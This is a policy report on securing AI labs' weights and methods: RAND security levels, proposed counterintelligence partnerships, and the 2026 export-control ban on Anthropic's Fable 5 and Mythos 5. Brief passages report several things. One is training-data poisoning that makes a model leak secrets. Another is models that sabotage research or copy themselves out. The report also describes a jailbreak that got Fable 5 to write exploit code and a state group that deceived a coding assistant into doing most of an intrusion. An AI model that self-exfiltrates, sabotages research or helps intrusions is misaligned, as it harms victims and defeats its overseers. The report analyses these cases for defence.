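### How RAND studied the theft of methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 framework to algorithmic insights. They list 44 routes, 38 of them from the earlier work. The six new ones are former employees, conversations designed to draw out a researcher, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, watching over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

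The researchers relied mainly on expert judgement. Twenty specialists received worksheets before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended and the other ten contributed remotely. The specialists judged whether each class of attacker could use each route and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers turned these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences to find levels that were too weak or needlessly strict. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and asked participants and people from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to look for mistakes.

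The result is a structured survey of opinion, and nobody has tested the levels against real attackers. The panel included three specialists in human intelligence and eight in security engineering or leadership, but only one in AI research, so it was probably better at judging how a spy would work than how much the defences would slow down a laboratory.

Its most important finding is that human routes are highly feasible for every class of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state with $1 billion. The experts gave similar ratings to exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. These routes work because the defender makes mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need much skill. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI fits the finding if, as the company believed, one private individual did it. The intruder got hold of researchers' discussions but didn't reach the models.

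A state may not need its best espionage tools to get a training method. It can send someone to a conference or wait for an employee to leave. Many researchers may not recognise that what they know is secret, because their field has long valued open discussion.

### What levels 3, 4 and 5 would demand

The levels for methods build on those for weights. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. The burden grows quickly from level 3 up.

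| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker to stop | criminal syndicates and insiders | most ordinary state operations | most top-priority state operations |
| Compartments | code names, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | separate encryption keys, and two people for access to the most sensitive material | separate buildings, staff and suppliers |
| Devices and places | no personal devices or removable drives | isolated networks and soundproof rooms | all work at approved secure sites |
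| Staff | screening of recruits and monitoring of unusual behaviour | approval of foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, review of publications | government clearance or an equivalent, tighter travel limits, possibly housing on site |

Level 3 is strict by the standards of a software company but familiar to defence contractors. It includes controls on copying text between programs, as Ding did to get Google's documents out without immediate detection. Level 4 affects employees' private lives. They have to take holidays so that colleagues can fill in and notice anything odd, and guards may search their bags on the way out. The company may also give different people slightly different versions of a secret, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. At level 5, security takes priority even when an important system has broken down.

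Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalisation with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. If the company has no compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

At level 3, a member of the training team writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the recipe, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams. At level 4, two people have to approve the summary, and her copy carries a mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator forwards her question, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people supervise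 its transfer to her on a storage device.

A foreign intelligence service that recruited Dr. Chen would get the full recipe if the company had no compartments, but only a summary if it did. A recruit on the training team could hand over the recipe at any security level, much as Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the bomb design. At level 5, however, a service that wanted all of the company's methods would have to recruit someone in every compartment.

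Compartments have drawbacks for Dr. Chen too. The summary gives her what she asked for, but the full recipe might have shown her something she didn't know to ask about. She also has to wait, and if each request takes two working days and her project depends on ten in sequence, the project takes four weeks longer.

AI assistants add to the problem. An assistant that has read all of a company's code is especially useful to a researcher, but it can reveal one team's methods to another, a risk that security staff at leading developers raised with RAND. A company with strict compartments would have to give each compartment an assistant with access to less information. The more research a developer hands over to AI, the more this restriction will hinder its work.

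### What the companies promise and what outsiders think

Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Syndicates and insiders are RAND's class 3, so those commitments do not cover attacks by states. Anthropic limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), but when the company announced tighter security in May 2025, it said the measures were aimed chiefly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

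Outsiders mostly can't check even these commitments. RAND's modest guess is that most frontier developers may already have the level 1 and 2 measures for protecting their methods.

Outside judgements range from cautious to scathing. The safety report says AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Arnold (2025), a political scientist, quotes a description of the leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He relies on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose authors had unusual access to insiders. The report found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. This finding concerns sabotage, which is probably much easier than getting a terabyte of data out. Arnold also writes that Chinese intelligence can probably already get at model weights,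 but he gives no documented case, so this is best read as a judgement about China's abilities.

The companies' own security staff provide better evidence that no developer was ready to defend against a state in early 2026. Some of them helped a non-profit task force write a draft standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though the people named don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force aims to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that no developer had reached it yet.

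The draft covers models that a company trains and uses internally, which largely avoids the problem of serving customers. It assumes that AI will soon do much of the research and that the most valuable models will be worth more inside the company than on sale. Those models would run on a network with no outside connection. Each set of weights would stay in one building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Anything too large for the limit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

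That last rule could prevent a company from training one model across several sites, since the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might need only one exchange a day, with the data carried by hand. They call this an open question and ask for better ideas.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the best next step for protecting weights. But almost two years later, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that commercial AI chips still lacked some of the features level 5 would need, and that such features take years to develop. They also doubted that a private company could vet its staff well enough without government help. The leaders consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI above every technical measure, which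 suggests they don't expect better defences to be enough.

### Whether the protection is worth its price

Neither RAND report estimates how much the higher levels would slow research. If level 5 slowed a company's research by a quarter, the company would lose six months of progress over two years. A foreign rival that started less than six months behind and didn't slow down would overtake it. If the company started with a two-year lead, the same defences might be worth the delay. The slowdown could be much smaller or larger than a quarter, and there is little evidence either way.

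Other drawbacks, such as the damage to recruitment, are harder to measure in months. At level 5, RAND envisages limiting the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, for instance "cleared U.S. persons", which would shut out many foreign colleagues. Companies can't grant government clearances, so they would depend on officials to decide whom they could employ on their most important work. Publishing less also gives outside scientists less to build on and fewer chances to find mistakes.

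The experts in the 2026 study disagreed about these trade-offs, but those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be very costly, and those who stressed the costs generally accepted that the threat was real. Most of the former intelligence people considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against a state, while some of the cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

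A state or criminal group with stolen weights could remove a model's safeguards, and preventing that may justify losing several months of progress even for a company with no lead to protect. Many of the same defences would also help contain the company's own AI. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company as a kind of insider threat, and expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states. After what OpenAI's systems did in 2026, a developer has reason to want such defences even if it thinks the danger from China is exaggerated.

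Strong protection is easier to justify for weights than for methods. Weights are stored on a limited number of machines, so even strict rules can leave most employees' daily work unchanged. Methods are in people's heads and conversations, so protecting them means restricting the people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. For a company at the frontier, level 3 seems a better choice for methods, because it addresses the risk from insiders with a burden that other industries already bear. Protecting methods also requires protecting the weights, since weights reveal some of the methods used to make them.

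Secure buildings, trustworthy suppliers and a system for vetting staff can take years to set up, so a developer that waits for proof of a theft will be too late. But the developer can prepare without imposing all the restrictions at once. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Building a shielded data centre early costs money but doesn't slow research much, and the company can put off the travel bans and sealed compartments until it has a model that justifies them.

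## The proposal to give private AI labs counterintelligence protection

An AI company that wants to keep out a foreign state needs things that only a government has, such as secret intelligence about the attackers and the power to grant security clearances. In 2026 several witnesses urged Congress to have federal agencies provide more of this help while the companies stay private. President Trump had already ordered agencies to offer much of it. Others have proposed moving the most advanced AI research into a national project run or closely controlled by the government.

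### Feith's compact

Feith, a senior fellow at the conservative think tank Hudson Institute, gave the House Intelligence Committee the most detailed version of the proposal. His testimony also covers topics such as drones near bomber bases and Chinese equipment in the power grid. He names three threats to AI labs: state hackers, disloyal insiders and large-scale distillation.

No company can match the capabilities of state hackers, so Feith wants permanent channels for officials to pass classified warnings to the labs and help them deal with break-ins. The labs would have to secure their weights and internal systems, as well as the cloud providers and contractors they depend on.

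To guard against insiders, he wants officials to help with vetting and investigations, and labs to watch for unusual behaviour, misuse of privileged access and undisclosed affiliations. His example is Linwei Ding, and he cites the espionage verdict that the judge later set aside. Vetting would probably have found nothing when Google hired Ding, because his known job search in China began later. Monitoring was more likely to catch him, since Google's logs recorded his uploads.

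Labs can take most of Feith's measures against distillation themselves, such as identity checks, usage limits and monitoring for coordinated accounts that work through resellers. He also wants "consequences for state-backed circumvention". But the NSA, CISA and the FBI have claimed only that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, so a penalty reserved for state-backed cases might not apply to any of the six companies they named.

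Feith calls the bargain a "durable government-industry security compact". The government would supply intelligence, vetting and quick help after an attack, and the labs would meet "serious standards" for access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response. He doesn't say what those standards are, who would check them or what would happen to a lab that fell short. The cost depends heavily on the standards. A compact could require RAND's level 3, which would be familiar to a defence contractor, or level 5, which might mean housing staff on site.

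### The counterintelligence threshold

The leading AI labs are well known, but Feith worries more about how to recognise a start-up whose prototype suddenly works, in AI or in another field such as quantum computing, fusion or space communications. Within six months, a company that security officials had no reason to know about may have something Chinese intelligence wants, at which point Feith says it has crossed a "counterintelligence threshold". He argues that the government has no systematic way of noticing this and often finds out only when the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion.

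He proposes that the intelligence agencies lead an effort, with the FBI and several departments, to identify such companies. A company past the threshold would get a named contact, threat intelligence, a voluntary security assessment and advice on foreign investors. It would take on binding obligations later, if it received classified information or sensitive contracts.

Feith doesn't define the threshold, and doing so would be hard for AI. The amount of compute a company uses is easy to measure, but a small team with little compute can discover a valuable training method. If officials set the threshold low enough to include every such team, they would have to protect thousands of companies. They would also have to guard the list of those companies closely, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to identify obscure firms whose work the United States considers valuable.

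Nvidia's AI chips made it an obvious target for spying years ago. In November 2026 the chairmen of three House committees asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a closed briefing. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), they wanted to know about Nvidia's precautions against spying and about Huang's dealings with a Megaspeed executive whom press reports had described as a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has since answered questions from other committees and is due to appear at a classified hearing, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear for classified hearing with House Intelligence Committee*. No court has tested the allegation, but it illustrates why a named contact would be useful, since an executive who meets hundreds of customers can't investigate each of them.

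### The July hearing and the quantum comparison

Former officials had made a similar argument to the same committee on July 21, 2026, at a hearing on threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed years of focus on counterterrorism, which had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said the MSS would now be looking at frontier AI companies.

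Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies were now targets. He expected AI to help detect human spies by doing kinds of analysis that people can't. He also criticised the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports to China, arguing that chip production gives the United States a large structural advantage in AI. The witnesses were experienced, but in Defense One's account of the hearing, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), none of them cited a case of a foreign service placing a spy in an AI lab.

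Defense One also noted that AI has no dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research. The FBI already coordinates a team that protects quantum technology from spies and hackers. Trump's order of June 22, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), gave the FBI 60 days to propose how many more people the team needs. Other agencies must coordinate with the team before they approach quantum companies or universities about security.

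One expert quoted in Nextgov's *White House expected to direct intelligence agencies to protect quantum research* (2026) explained that such a team was overdue because a rival can recruit a researcher, co-opt a supplier or buy a laboratory through a private equity fund. Rivals can use the same methods just as well against AI labs.

The memorandum on AI that Trump had signed on June 5, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), addresses many of the same issues as Feith's proposal.

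| | AI memorandum, June 5, 2026 | Quantum order, June 22, 2026 | Feith's proposal for AI labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads | defence and energy secretaries, intelligence director, NSA | FBI | intelligence agencies, with the FBI and several departments |
| Help for companies | threat intelligence, vetting, joint exercises and research, data-centre security | threat information and outreach | classified threat intelligence, vetting, investigations, incident coordination |
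| Duties for companies | none, as it covers only "willing" ones | none | standards for access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response |

Trump had already ordered most of the help that Feith wants, but the AI labs still lack a single team to call and a set of obligations. The FBI isn't among the agencies that the memorandum directs to help AI companies protect their technology, although it is responsible for counterintelligence. The agencies involved need to coordinate their approaches only "when practicable". Giving AI a team like the quantum one would be a small change that seems worth making even if the larger compact never happens.

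### What the agencies have done so far

The NSA's AI centre began with general guidance on running AI systems securely, including ways to protect weights, which it published with the FBI, CISA and allied agencies in April 2024. The FBI had approached companies more directly in October 2023, when its director, Christopher Wray, brought the domestic security chiefs of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to Silicon Valley to warn technology firms about Chinese theft. The most specific public warning so far is the September 2026 advisory on distillation.

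President Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 made it government policy to protect the AI industry from foreign intelligence services. It gave officials 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities adequately covered threats to AI. The intelligence director had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and how a foreign state might attack them. Both deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025, and neither result seems to be public. President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum with one of his own in June 2026.

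Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's AI testing office work with leading developers to protect them from hackers and insiders. It also recommended a centre led by Homeland Security to share warnings about AI security. The plan set no deadlines for either. The 2026 memorandum turned the first recommendation into an order. The centre's prospects look worse because CISA, the Homeland Security agency best suited to run it, was absent from the White House's new AI task force, as Geller (2026) noted in October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

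Some analysts would rather use an existing legal category. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that officials designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would entitle them to threat intelligence and quick help after an attack. However, that category is part of CISA's framework, so the designation would be less useful if CISA has lost influence over AI policy.

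The June memorandum gave agencies until October 3, 2026 to form their partnerships. On December 8 the NSA announced that it was working with the labs against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency gave no example of such targeting and didn't describe its help to the labs. At the time, it was also defending itself against reports that it was holding back the labs' research.

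Counterintelligence help may be less dependable for a lab that is in a dispute with the government. Under the same memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a model that soldiers depend on. An agency head may grant exceptions for up to a year, including for threat-intelligence sharing. An agency could presumably still warn a company without a contract. But it would be safer to keep warnings out of contract disputes, because a foreign spy's interest in a lab doesn't depend on the lab's relations with the Pentagon.

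### Proposals for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that private companies couldn't be trusted to protect or control AI much more intelligent than people. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, he predicted that the US government would start its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. The companies would keep a role, perhaps like that of the contractors that build the Pentagon's aircraft. He thought only a government could vet staff thoroughly, defend the site against a hostile state and place such a powerful technology under a proper chain of command.

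Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. It mainly proposed that Congress fund long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give their orders its highest priority. The proposal is less drastic than its name suggests, because it didn't call for moving researchers to guarded sites.

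In its June memorandum, the Trump administration instead directed agencies to adapt commercial models wherever they can and to plan secure computing centres for them. A 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models at its national laboratories, CSIS reports. That is less than the cost of developing one leading model from scratch. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA chief responsible AI officer, writes in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States can't replicate the technology it buys from the labs. A state project would therefore have to take over the labs' staff and computers, or hire the companies to do the work.

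A partial version already exists at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, which runs OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. Such arrangements protect commercial models better, but the think tank CSIS points out that American officials could mistake an intruder who wants only a company's trade secrets for one who is probing nuclear systems, and retaliate much more strongly. CSIS adds that the prospect of such retaliation could also deter some intruders.

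### The danger of provoking China

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues against a Manhattan Project for AI. The original Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public for years, but satellites can detect the enormous data centres that an AI project would need. The paper argues that China would try to stop the project if it believed the United States was about to gain permanent military superiority. China could hack the project, sabotage its power supply or, in the worst case, bomb the data centres. The United States would react in the same way to a Chinese project, according to the paper, which calls the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

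The stand-off is stable only if each side can see roughly what the other is doing. Some espionage is therefore useful, because a government that can't find out how far its rival has got may assume the worst and attack too early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want strong protection for weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups.

The strength of this argument depends on how much Beijing would fear a state project. An attack on American data centres could start a war, so China would need to be very confident that the project was both close to success and intolerable. China might also see little difference between a state project and private labs with NSA protection and Pentagon contracts, in which case Feith's compact would carry some of the same danger. But that would be an odd reason to leave the labs easy to steal from, since the two governments could tell each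 other directly about their most dangerous projects.

### Cryptography as a small trial

American labs may already face some of the restrictions of classified research. AI has become good at finding weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA is considering strict rules for using it that way, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters article based on two unnamed people. Researchers doing sensitive work would need government security clearances. The NSA might see important findings first, and the labs would limit what customers could do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly paused their own research in this area at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

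One of the sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Comparing these figures exaggerates the damage, because the pause affects only one field and the 90-day estimate is for models in general. But if a national project covered every field, a two-month pause while staff waited for clearances could use up two-thirds of that lead.

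Some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Companies would have to get exemptions for them or reassign the research to Americans. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies will do the research anyway.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide how the labs do this work. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the NSA denies slowing anything down and told reporters its help lets companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence". The case for secrecy is also unusually strong in encryption, because keeping a newly found weakness quiet gives banks and governments time to replace the broken method, even if a rival finds the same weakness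 a few months later. There is no comparable reason to keep quiet about a better way to train a chatbot.

### Researchers of Chinese descent

Counterintelligence can drive away the people it is meant to protect. The main precedent is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and ended in February 2022. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with 148 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law used against Ding. Many of the others were against academics accused of failing to disclose ties to China on grant applications.

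Several of those cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a year after arresting him. The initiative also had successes. Yanjun Xu, an MSS officer who had tried to obtain aircraft engine technology, received a 20-year sentence after American agents lured him to Belgium. Investigators began with what he did, which is a better model for AI labs than searching through people's paperwork.

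Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said his review had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute. He ended it partly because its name and scope had led people to think there was bias. At a House hearing on June 25, 2026, the senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, gave a not quite accurate account, saying the government had ended the initiative after finding that it unfairly targeted Chinese American scientists, according to notes published in Small Wars Journal's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026).

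The belief did harm whether or not it was correct. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. Even much lower shares would be serious for AI. Khanna said 38 percent of top American AI researchers are of Chinese origin. If a tenth of them left, the United States would lose almost 4 percent of its top researchers, many of them presumably to Chinese competitors.

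At the June hearing, John C. Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to base security policy on specific evidence of conduct instead of ancestry, and not to turn paperwork errors into crimes. He also asked it to limit restrictions to cases with real signs of foreign government control, add safeguards against bias, and fund language access and education. According to Legis1, Khanna confronted another witness, Michael Lucci, over earlier posts calling for naturalised Chinese Americans to lose their citizenship.

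Feith's list of warning signs mostly passes Yang's test, because it covers what people do. "Undisclosed affiliations" and vetting are harder to reconcile with the test, because an employee with parents in Shanghai has more to disclose than one with parents in Ohio. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and its monitoring catches both but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. Investigators then have 42 suspects, 40 of them innocent. If the system gives extra weight to family in China, most of the 40 will be of Chinese descent, and a spy with no such family is more likely to escape detection. Atomic spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who was German, and David Greenglass, who was American, would have been hard to find that way.

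China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) puts pressure on people through relatives in China, so a lab that ignores family ties leaves employees with relatives there without help. The better approach is probably to offer these employees a confidential contact who will help if someone threatens their relatives, and to keep what they report out of promotion decisions. This would require trust, which the China Initiative reduced.

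### Outside scrutiny of safety

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a model is dangerous. Independent researchers find many faults by using models that are on sale, and they couldn't test one that never left a guarded building. Employees who saw a problem would risk prosecution if they talked about it. Officials already say little about work that isn't a state project. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new models, but that its deputy director didn't say which companies take part.

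Supporters of a national project can answer that government experts would do the testing and that the agencies could give a few outsiders security clearances to check their work. This would help, but cleared outsiders can't publish what they find without permission. The agencies would also be inspecting models they intend to use, and an agency that badly wants a powerful model has a reason to be lenient.

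Feith's compact needn't have this effect. A lab can keep its weights and training methods secret and still publish how its model behaved in safety tests, although some results will reveal a little about the methods. A compact might even expose more problems. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 break-in. If labs had to report break-ins in return for classified warnings, officials would learn about them, and Congress could require labs to publish a summary of each one after repairing the damage.

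## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back in late June, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to stop people from using an AI model, and it came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI. Officials mainly wanted to keep foreign military intelligence services from misusing the models' hacking skills, and the export controls did little to stop anyone from stealing the models.

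### How export law reaches a model

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of commodities, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use them. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. So is releasing it inside the United States to a foreign person, meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

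*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might control: a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. Export-control law applies most clearly to weights. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens the weights file at Anthropic's office in San Francisco, Anthropic has probably exported technology to Canada. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them wouldn't affect ordinary users. The law might also cover some outputs, such as instructions for using controlled hacking tools. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for banning the whole model.

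Access is the hardest to fit into the law. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no code or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on these opinions since and that the bureau still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote use, which would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had that power.

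The department could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code is a deemed export, but giving them the object code that a computer runs isn't, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. The comparison understates the risk with AI, since Alibaba collected Claude's answers on such a large scale. But Alibaba never had the model itself, so the department's reading is still strained.

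### The 2025 rule on weights

The government had tried a narrower control before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. It did not cover open-weight models, and foreign customers could still use closed ones because the rule had no provision on remote use.

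The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with regulation. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the administration promised a replacement. When officials grew worried about Anthropic's models a year later, the control list still had no entry for a model or its weights, so they had to find another legal route.

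### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, deals mainly with models that are good at hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

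The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and let the government use it for up to 30 days. The developer then gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The government helps choose these partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

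One clause says that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that the order doesn't invoke one.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

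Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that the ban could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever had worried the government.

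The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company of a new licence requirement. Such letters take effect without public notice or comment, and the bureau has often sent them to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the tool was familiar but nobody had used it this broadly.

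Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual support for concern about that risk, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

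A worldwide ban makes some practical sense, because Chinese companies had already used resellers and false identities to reach Claude, and a spy could do the same from an account in Portugal. But a spy could also use an account in Ohio, which the letter still allowed in principle.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on June 18 whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 act. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether other available models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the ban lifted. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed at a July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required.

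Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court with much less reason to decide whether access to a model is an export.

### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. The letter didn't explain why officials had become alarmed that week.

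The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had used a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. If someone could do this reliably with any software, Fable 5, the public version, would be nearly as useful to a hacker as Mythos 5.

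The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which it said programmers do every day.

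Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws and, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable ones could find them all, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code. If that's right, the ban kept nothing in the Amazon report from Chinese intelligence, which could have got the same help from a Chinese company. The tests don't rule out that a similar trick would have worked on more dangerous requests. Anthropic said nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but the government hasn't published its own assessment, so outsiders can't compare the two.

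The general fear had some basis. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding assistant to break into about 30 organisations, and it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the group convinced the assistant that it was doing defensive security tests and had it do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The group got into only a few of its targets, but it used a model considerably weaker than Fable 5.

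Some observers suspected that the government had another motive, hostility toward Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February after it refused to relax limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The suspicion became less plausible two weeks later, when the government asked OpenAI to hold back its new model too. Hostility may still help explain why the government gave Anthropic a formal order but only made a request of OpenAI.

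### What changed before the models returned

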